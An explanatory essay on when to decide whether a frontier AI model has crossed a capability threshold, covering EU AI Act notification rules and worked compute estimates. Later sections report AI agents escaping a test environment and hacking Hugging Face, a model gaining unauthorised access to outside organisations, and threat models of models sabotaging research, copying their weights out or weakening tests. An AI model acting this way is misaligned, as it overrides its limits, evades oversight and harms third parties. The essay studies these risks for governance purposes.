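# When to Decide Whether an AI Model Has Crossed a Capability Threshold: During Training, Before Release or After Deployment

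## What a threshold determination is, and when one can be made

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model, or a stand-in for that level, at which extra duties begin for the model's developer. These duties range from telling a regulator that the model exists to securing the files that contain it or holding back its release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written such thresholds into a safety policy, and the European Union has written one into law. A threshold determination is the decision about whether a given model has crossed a threshold. It can be made at almost any point from the first plan for a model to years after its release. The timing is in dispute because people learn more about a model over time but become less able to act on what they learn.

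### Two kinds of threshold

Some thresholds measure what goes into a model, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU presumes that a model belongs to its most heavily regulated class if that number exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take a thousand chips about a year. A company knows roughly how many chips it has booked and for how long, so it can estimate the total before training starts and calculate it before release. An outsider, such as the firm renting out the chips, can check the figure.

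Other thresholds describe something the model can do. A common example is giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives a more exact one for the company's Critical tier of cybersecurity ability. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems with no human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. An order for chips does not show whether a model can do this, so a determination requires a model to test or a good argument about a model that does not exist yet.

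Compute is a proxy for ability, and ability is a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore treat compute as a first filter that picks out models worth a closer look, and measured ability as the trigger for safety measures. Practice has roughly followed that split, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes company policies based on abilities and government rules based on compute. But compute is a crude filter, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the compute used in a model's first, longest stage of training as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. Heim and Koessler explain why, citing estimates that improvements made after that stage can be equivalent to as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in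 training compute, while the extra training involved usually adds only about 1% to the count.

### Forecasts, measurements and revisions

Determining whether a model has crossed a compute threshold is mostly arithmetic. For a threshold based on a measured ability, a determination can be a forecast that a model will cross it, a measurement showing that a model has crossed it, or a revision of an earlier finding.

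In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* announced that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High, the tier below Critical, in cybersecurity. OpenAI based this on the trend in its models' scores. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The announcement was a cautious forecast about models that nobody had yet tested.

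Eight months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased Astra, which it had been evaluating for a few days. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the threshold. The September finding is both a measurement, because it rests on tests of the model itself, and a revision, because it replaces the weaker finding from August. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra two days later, with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

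A revision can also lower a model's risk classification. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggest that when tests leave real uncertainty about a model, its developer should restrict and monitor it for a period such as 12 months. They suggest the developer could then reclassify the model as posing no severe risk if no clear evidence of danger has turned up.

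A forecast and a measurement made at almost the same time can also give different answers about whether a threshold has been met. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two Anthropic documents that address it. In a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the safety report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it judged that this model had not met the threshold, though it was unsure. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the filing is about where the research is heading and the report is about one model. But if a rule requires a single yes or no for each model, it is unclear how the filing should count.

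### What a developer knows, and can still stop, at each stage

A developer can first assess a model while planning its training run. Its budget of chips and time tells it roughly how much compute it will use, but it knows very little about what the model will be able to do. It can test earlier models and small experimental ones and extrapolate from the results. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends this but warns that some abilities appear only at larger scale, in which case the small models give no warning. Stopping is easiest at this stage because the company can still delay the run, train a smaller model or change the data. The new model also doesn't exist yet, so no one can steal it.

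Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a vast body of text by predicting what comes next. Training can take several months. Developers save copies of the model along the way and can test them for dangerous abilities. They can still pause, but they have already paid for the computing used so far. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, also exist by now, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anderljung and colleagues stress that theft is possible well before release, which is one of their reasons for starting regulation at the development stage.

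Next the developer fine-tunes the model, training it further so that it follows instructions, does particular jobs well and refuses harmful requests. Testers now have something close to the product. But testing a model trained to refuse may reveal little about what the underlying model can do, so Shevlane and colleagues want tests throughout development. The developer can still stop training at this stage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models that the company meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

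Internal use comes next, often well before release. Staff use the model for real work, typically coding, and see how well it does. Shevlane and colleagues thought the model might need testing even before this stage, because a capable model could insert subtle flaws into the code it writes. The developer can cut off access at any time, and in August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and during development for a model at the Critical level, regardless of any plans for release.

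Release exposes the model to far more people than any earlier step. Just before release, the developer has its fullest test results so far and its last chance to keep the model from the public altogether. After release, the developer can still monitor use, add restrictions or switch the model off if it runs on the developer's own computers and customers reach it over the internet, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

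The developer may later update the model by training it on data from real use or connecting it to new tools. Shevlane and colleagues propose testing any update that could raise the risk before it is released, and repeating the whole process for a large change. By this time, many users have tried things that no tester thought of, so people know more about the model than at any earlier stage.

People other than the developer can also change a model. Some customers fine-tune a hosted model through a service that the developer runs and can close. Anyone who has the weights can alter them privately, and the developer may never find out. Restricting access to the weights does not always prevent this. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues.

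### Why a released model can do more than its tests found

Elicitation is the effort to see a model's best work, by asking clearly and allowing decent tools and enough time. Under-elicitation is judging a model without enough of that effort, like judging whether a carpenter could build a staircase by a shelf they put up in an hour with a borrowed hammer. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, much as a course in staircase-building would change what the carpenter knows. Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a way to work in steps. Like a proper workshop for the carpenter, it can improve the work without changing the model itself. Inference compute is the computing power that a model uses while working on a task, and increasing it is like giving the carpenter a week instead of an hour.

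The carpenter comparison comes from Anderljung and colleagues, who used it only for tools. The best-known case from those years involved prompting instead. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly, as Shevlane and colleagues recall. The weights had not changed, so earlier findings about what GPT-3 could not do partly reflected how people had prompted it. Establishing what a model can do has not become simpler since. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of leading systems as depending on context, prompting, tools and other surrounding software, and calls the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature.

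### Two errors and a dilemma

A wrong determination is either a missed crossing, which leaves a model above the threshold free of the duties that should apply to it, or a false alarm, which applies those duties to a model below the threshold.

A missed crossing mostly harms outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack that the model made possible. Shevlane and colleagues warn that companies may release risky models because they trust a reassuring test result too much, in which case a poor test could do more harm than admitting ignorance. A false alarm first harms the developer, through delay and unneeded security, and then the customers who wait or go without. Anderljung and colleagues add that excessive rules can hold back safety research and that developers with fewer resources need particular protection from the burden.

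OpenAI's measures of August 2026 give some idea of how much money and time it can take to act on an uncertain finding. The company reported high costs and delays to its research, and its monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. The alarm about Astra proved correct, and OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. But OpenAI would have spent much of the same money and time even if Astra had turned out to be below the threshold.

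The effects of a false alarm also tend to appear sooner than those of a missed crossing. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable parties, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective. A developer judging its own model will feel the effects of a false alarm within weeks, but may feel those of a missed crossing much later, or not at all. Moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely. Heim and Koessler note that a compute threshold may include harmless models if it is set low and miss dangerous ones if it is set high.

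Making the decision earlier or later involves a different kind of trade-off. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described its general form in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". A developer can easily cancel a model at the planning stage, but can only guess what it would be able to do. A year after publishing the weights, the developer may know exactly what the model can do but have no way to withdraw it.

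The Collingridge dilemma is a tendency, not a law. If it always held, no society could manage a dangerous technology, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes, and nuclear power was Collingridge's own leading case. In both, engineers built precaution into the equipment and routines, and the danger was concentrated in a fairly small number of competent organisations. Frontier AI looks a little like this while a few companies hold the weights, but much less so once the weights are public. The article also lists diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest things to control, which describes general-purpose AI rather well.

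Collingridge's remedies included keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct. Anderljung and colleagues similarly ask AI developers to keep the ability to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by not publishing its weights until doing so seems safe enough.

### Where to put the decision

The two early proposals both called for assessments at several stages. Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing weaker models before a training run, then testing the new model at regular intervals during training, before release and after it, with the option of ending a deployment at any time. Anderljung and colleagues proposed assessments during training and immediately after it, then lighter ones about every three months while a model is in use. Both proposals attached consequences to the possible results at each stage, from postponing a training run to withdrawing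 a model.

A legislator or company that has to specify when a duty begins needs something narrower, and there are three main positions. The first is to decide before or during training, while the developer can still change or cancel the model and before anyone can misuse it. The second is to decide just before release, when testers have the finished model but the public does not. The third is to decide again after deployment, because further training, new tools and inventive users can bring a model past a threshold it had not reached at release.

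## The EU duty to notify when a threshold is met or foreseen

The European Union asks for an early determination on the largest models. Its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence in force since August 2024, requires a company to notify the European Commission when a model has passed 10^25 FLOP of training compute or is going to. The company has two weeks to do so, and that period can start while it is still planning the training run. The duty comes from Articles 51 and 52, and recitals 111 and 112 of the preamble partly explain it. The Commission explains its interpretation of these provisions in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

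### How a model enters the regulated class

The Act has a class called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks competently, and other developers can build them into their own products. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk class automatically if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to that level under criteria in an annex to the Act. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

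In section 2.3.3 of its guidelines, the Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change as models improve, so a model at the frontier one year may fall well short of it a few years later. The definition is also hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet. Article 51 therefore adds a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can change that number or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

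The duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once a model is in the class, its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.

### When the two weeks start

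The European Commission's *Article 52* says the provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The provider identifies the first case by measuring that the running total of compute has passed 10^25 FLOP, and the second by forecasting that it will.

*Recital 112*, a part of the preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the legislators' reasons for including forecasts in the duty to notify. Companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can foresee crossing the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, anticipate a release and start talking to the provider. The legislators considered this especially important for models planned for open-source release, because the rules may be harder to enforce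 afterwards.

The Commission turned this into a procedure in section 2.3.2 of its guidelines. A provider should estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the provider should notify within two weeks. Otherwise, it should keep tracking actual and expected compute, during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify if the total reaches or will reach the threshold.

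Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a law firm's briefing, calls these obligations onerous because companies must continually invest in accurate monitoring and keep precise records. That seems overstated for the companies most affected, since anyone training a model close to 10^25 FLOP is spending a great deal on chips and will want to track how they are used anyway. The complaint is fairer for later work on a model, which several teams may carry out over years without anyone keeping a running total of compute.

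The guidelines also require less certainty than the Act does before a provider must notify. Article 52 refers to knowing that the requirement "will be met", while the Commission expects notice once a provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet it. A company that sees a 60% chance of extending a training run past the threshold does not know that its model will cross it, but should probably notify under the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a cautious provider will follow them.

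A false alarm at this stage places little burden on the provider, which does not have to delay a training run or wait for permission. The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. The provider submits it through the EU SEND online platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

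The notice can also come well before the extra duties apply. Under section 2.3.1 of the guidelines, a model counts as a model with systemic risk when it actually meets the condition, which happens partway through training if it qualifies through compute. Yet in section 2.2 the Commission wants providers to assess systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, which it considers to begin with the large pre-training run. The two passages are not fully consistent about when the duties begin. The safest course for a provider that expects to cross the threshold is to act from the start of that run as though it already had.

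### Which compute counts

Recital 111 covers computation meant to enhance a model's capabilities, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. In Annex A.1 of its guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to those capabilities.

A provider that trains a model on synthetic data, which is data generated by an AI model, must count the compute used to generate it if the public cannot access that data. This includes the compute for samples the provider discarded. In the Commission's example, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it could not have picked those 10 without making the others. A company that merges the weights of several existing models into a new one must also count the compute used to train each of them.

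Some computing does not count:

- running evaluations, or attacking the model to look for weaknesses
- research that helps only by teaching the staff something, such as failed experiments whose results they discard
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- training the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another, usually larger, one

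Leaving out evaluations makes sense, since more testing should not bring a provider closer to regulation. The exclusion for distillation is harder to defend. A company could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent model and then distil it into a small one using a tenth of the threshold compute. The small model might keep much of the parent's ability, but the compute used to train the parent would not count towards the small model's total.

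### A model that starts just below the threshold

Annex A.2 of the guidelines offers two ways to estimate compute. The simpler one suits dense language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text. Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words into which developers divide the training text. The formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 300 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, this gives:

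6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 10% below the threshold. If the developer plans no other training, it does not have to notify anyone, but it must keep tracking the total.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider judges it accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the estimate is 9.0 × 10^24, the true number could be as low as 6.3 × 10^24 or as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. An error of this size is easy to make with the Commission's other method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running for 21 days at 50% of their peak would perform about 9.0 × 10^24 operations. If they actually ran at 65%, they would perform about 1.17 × 10^25.

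A provider that did everything the Commission asked could therefore still miss a crossing if its estimate was between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, or raise a false alarm if it was between 10^25 and about 1.43 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, the duty to notify depends on the estimate itself, even when the top of the range is above the threshold.

The provider should find the mistake as it tracks actual compute use. If its records show that the model took 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, it has to notify the Commission. On a strict reading of Article 52, the two-week notification period began when the total passed 10^25, perhaps months earlier, and there is no exception for honest underestimates. Still, the Commission would have a weak case for fining a company over an error within the margin it allowed.

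Suppose the estimate was right, and after pre-training the developer decides to improve the model's reasoning with reinforcement learning that will take another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The notification period starts when the developer can foresee this total, which will normally be when it settles on the plan. If it approves the plan on 1 March and starts the run on 1 April, it must notify by 15 March. The model will not cross the threshold until halfway through the run, after the first 1 × 10^24 FLOP.

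| What happens | Total compute | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| It plans pre-training only | 9.0 × 10^24 expected | Keep watching the total |
| It approves the reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^25 expected | Notify within two weeks |
| It is halfway through the reinforcement learning | 10^25 reached | Comply with the extra duties once the total exceeds this |

If the developer had planned the reinforcement learning from the start, its first estimate should have been 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the notification period would have started before pre-training. A provider cannot postpone the notice by estimating one stage at a time, because the Commission asks for the cumulative compute that the provider will use. A company's intent can be hard to prove, however, because plans change often during development, and an internal document that lists reinforcement learning as an option does not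 show that anyone had decided on it.

The rule on discarded data can also determine whether a developer must notify. Suppose the developer skips the reinforcement learning but gets 200 billion of its 5 trillion training tokens from an earlier model of the same size, by generating 2 trillion tokens and keeping the best tenth. Generating text takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, so the whole batch adds about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25. If the Commission counted only the samples that the developer kept, the total would be about 9.1 × 10^24 and no notice would be due.

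### Arguing that a model should not be in the class

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue in its notice that the model exceptionally does not present systemic risk, following the procedure in section 2.3.3 of the guidelines. The most natural argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities because it will not match the most advanced models. If the model hasn't been trained yet, the provider can submit forecast benchmark scores, for example ones extrapolated from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe anything else that may affect the model's abilities, such as its size, training data and the tools it is likely to use.

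The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The European Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, which should help the model in the example because it is only 10% over. The Commission will also consider expected benchmark scores, which are the weakest part of an early determination because they forecast abilities that nobody can yet measure. Shevlane and colleagues' warning that some abilities appear only at larger scale also applies here.

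A provider cannot keep a model out of the systemic-risk class by pointing to planned safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers or restricting who can use it. The Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The safeguards can help the provider meet its duties once the model is in the class. The Commission's position seems right, at least for a decision made before training, because nobody can yet know whether the safeguards will work, and the provider could remove them later.

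Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the date of the rejection. A provider that ignores the duties while waiting for a decision is therefore taking a risk. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. Before a rejection, the provider has the right to see a draft of the decision, respond to it and consult the file.

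An acceptance is not permanent either. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or are going to, or if it learns that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Suppose the Commission accepts that the 300-billion-parameter model will score well below the leaders, and the developer later finds a training method that brings it level with them. The developer must then notify the Commission again, and the Commission can put the model in the class. In this case the EU does require the determination to be updated as a model's capabilities change, but only for models that have already crossed the compute threshold.

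### Dangerous models below the threshold

The gap is more serious for models that never reach 10^25 FLOP. In a footnote to section 2.3.2, the European Commission holds that, without a delegated act, only compute can trigger notification. The trigger is either reaching the 10^25 threshold or, for companies that modify someone else's model, using more than a third of its original compute. A test result showing that a smaller model could help someone build a biological weapon would not start the two-week notification period. Nor would a finding like OpenAI's in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, if the model had used less than 10^25 FLOP.

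The wording of the Act may go further than the guidelines. Article 52 requires notice when a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities. Compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. Read literally, the Act requires a provider to notify if it knows that its 9 × 10^24 FLOP model matches the most advanced models. The European Commission's summary of Article 52 also mentions the compute threshold and high-impact capabilities as alternatives, though the summary is not legally binding. However, recital 112 ties notice to the requirements that lead to the presumption, and so far compute is the only one that legislators have specified. The guidelines' reading is probably more workable, because "match or exceed the most advanced models" is too vague to trigger a two-week deadline. But it also allows a provider not to notify the Commission of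 a model that may already meet the Act's definition of a model with systemic risk.

The remaining safeguard is that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The provider's extra duties then start when it learns of the decision, not when the model first became dangerous. A provider that fails to report a model above the threshold is worse off, because its duties start when the model crosses the threshold and the Commission can fine it for failing to notify. The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons.

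The Commission has to find out about a model before designating it, and nobody is obliged to tell the Commission what a model below the threshold can do. It would have to rely on its own tests, the expert panel, press reports or people inside the company, and the model may already be on the market by the time it finds out. So the EU makes an early forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP, but may revise its forecast for models below that level late or not at all.

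How much this matters depends on how many dangerous models stay below the threshold. Heim and Koessler's estimates of the gains from improvements after pre-training suggest that more than a few could. On their figures, the model in the example could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more, while its counted compute rose only from 9.0 × 10^24 to about 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A delegated act that added capability benchmarks would narrow the gap, but providers would then need to run the tests before they knew whether to notify.

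### Compute spent after release

Recital 111 refers to activities that enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". The European Commission quotes that phrase in Annex A.1 of its guidelines, but it asks providers to monitor compute throughout a model's lifecycle. Under section 2.2, any further development by the same provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release.

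Suppose the developer in the example releases its model at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and carries out the reinforcement learning six months later. If only compute spent before deployment counts, the total stays at 9.0 × 10^24 and the developer never has to notify. Under the guidelines' approach, the total becomes 1.1 × 10^25, and the notification period starts when the developer plans the new training.

The Commission's reading is stronger. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but are not binding alone, and Article 51 refers to the cumulative compute used for a model's training, with no cut-off at release. Recital 111 also describes what the total "includes", which leaves room for other compute. Developers normally train an updated version before deploying it, so the extra compute still comes before that version's deployment. The narrow reading would encourage companies to release a model just below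 the threshold and finish training it afterwards.

A provider facing a fine could argue that the legislators chose the words "prior to deployment" deliberately, and that non-binding guidelines cannot extend a duty that carries penalties. The question will remain open until the Court of Justice rules on it. The Commission's approach also creates a difficulty for providers, because a product they improve for years could pass the threshold through many small updates, none large enough to attract attention.

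### What has changed since July 2025

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended large parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Articles 51 and 52. Its amendments skip from Article 50, on labelling AI-generated content, to a paragraph of Article 56, on codes of practice. Other parts of the Act were postponed. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products from August 2028.

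The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act that changes the 10^25 figure or adds a benchmark. Nor does it appear to have revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The rules in the worked example therefore still hold in December 2026. But the Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, and it can amend or withdraw them without new legislation.

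### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission expected providers already training or planning a systemic-risk model for release after that date to notify it within two weeks of that date. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. For the first year, the Commission could accept or reject a provider's arguments and designate models, but could not impose fines.

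*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test models itself or have others do so, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or giving misleading answers. Before ordering a measure, it will usually hold talks in which the provider can offer commitments.

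The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mätzler takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their extra duties.

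Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* has more detail from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect another, then a fine if it still does not answer.

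By October the Commission had gone further and sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about two incidents from the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies offered voluntarily were insufficient.

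None of these accounts mentions a late or missing notice under Article 52, or a model that the Commission designated below the threshold. The requests concern how companies manage risks in models that the Commission already knows about. Finding others would take staff, and the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The omnibus now requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has set up a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. These may be the most likely ways for it to learn about an unreported model.

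Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents at all. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission interprets reaching the market fairly broadly, to include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. But it describes the duty to notify as covering models that a company is going to place on the EU market. A company that trained a model purely for its own research could therefore argue that it did not have to notify the Commission, however much compute it used.

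## The case for deciding before or during training

The case for an early determination rests on four premises:

1. A model can cause serious harm before its release.
2. The safeguards against that harm can take months to build.
3. The developer knows something useful about the model, at least its training compute, before training starts.
4. A decision is easiest to change before the developer has spent the money.

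If all four premises are true, deciding at release means acting after some of the danger has already passed or caused harm, with too little time to prepare for the rest. Critics mostly attack the third premise, because applying a capability threshold before training ends requires either forecasting the model's abilities or testing an unfinished model.

### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for the first premise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, argues that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal the weights, or an employee could secretly misuse the model. The model could also act against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers, and METR thinks this could happen even during training. METR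 accepts that testing just before sale makes sense for products like cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer. But society already expects people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

A model can be stolen even if it is never released. A developer that finds a model too dangerous can stop customers and staff from using it, but the weights are still on the developer's computers. For this reason, METR considers training much less reversible than deployment. The developer could delete the weights, but few companies would want to after paying for the training run.

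*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines AI companies' internal use of their own models. In one of its scenarios, a company uses a model with unintended goals to help develop its successors. The model could pass on those goals or weaken the tests that would reveal them, and each generation would have more influence over the next. In another, a few people gain great power from a system whose abilities no outsider knows about.

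Some proponents of deciding early expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside companies, and maybe only there. A company can use such a system to automate AI research, where skilled people are scarce, without showing competitors or regulators what it has. A determination tied to release would never cover a model that its developer kept for itself, though some laws, such as California's, also require reports on internal use.

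In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of its models when they escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had told them to do this, according to MLex (2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and called it unprecedented (Fatimah, 2026). The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

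Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that lawmakers learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to Stan. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also told the AI Office. They argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one for future incidents. One gap, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, is that the duty to report serious incidents starts only when a model is on the market. In the later wiki incident, outside researchers discovered the actions of OpenAI's agents before OpenAI or the AI Office did.

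The European Commission, whose guidelines already treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, told MLex that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green politician who also helped negotiate the Act, objected that this gives companies too little legal certainty. He believes the risk begins when the technology exists, not when the public gets access to it. In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

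The July incident is strong evidence for the first premise. It also suggests that an early determination achieves little unless it triggers the right duties. OpenAI had forecast months earlier that its new models could reach the High level in cybersecurity, but its framework tied the safeguards for that level to deployment.

### Time to prepare, and the cost of changing course

Some safeguards take a long time to build. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and concludes that protecting them from the most capable attackers will require much more investment over the coming years. A company that begins this work when training ends will have weights it cannot properly protect.

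Other safeguards can be put in place faster. OpenAI had stronger protections for Astra ready within four weeks of its August warning, but it had begun preparing for models with strong hacking abilities eight months before that. METR recommends that developers secure their weights before building more powerful models, and avoid training any model their safeguards could not handle. Developers can only follow that advice if they forecast what the model will be able to do.

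Stopping early also saves money. A developer that cancels a training run a tenth of the way through can use the remaining nine-tenths of the computing time for something else. Near the end of the run, the developer has an almost finished product, staff who want to use it and perhaps customers who expect it. The temptation to judge that the model is below the threshold grows with the spending, so a developer may find it easier to be honest about a model it has not yet built.

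Compute is the easiest thing to assess in advance, and the EU's duty to give notice before training relies on this. A developer can assess a model's abilities before training ends by testing copies of it as it trains, or by extrapolating from other models.

### Testing checkpoints

Developers already save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights partway through training, so that they can resume after a hardware failure without starting over. They can test a checkpoint on other chips while training continues, by giving it tasks related to the threshold, such as hacking exercises in a closed environment. During pre-training, testers usually need to fine-tune the copy briefly so it can follow instructions and attempt longer tasks. After several tests, they can plot the scores against the compute used so far and extend the curve to estimate the score at the end of the run.

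Widely spaced tests can leave long stretches of training without a check. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) called for a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A developer using fourfold steps might test at 10^25 FLOP and next at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, when the run ends. Three-quarters of the run's compute would be used between those two tests. Testing after every tenth of the run would leave much smaller gaps but take more staff time and compute.

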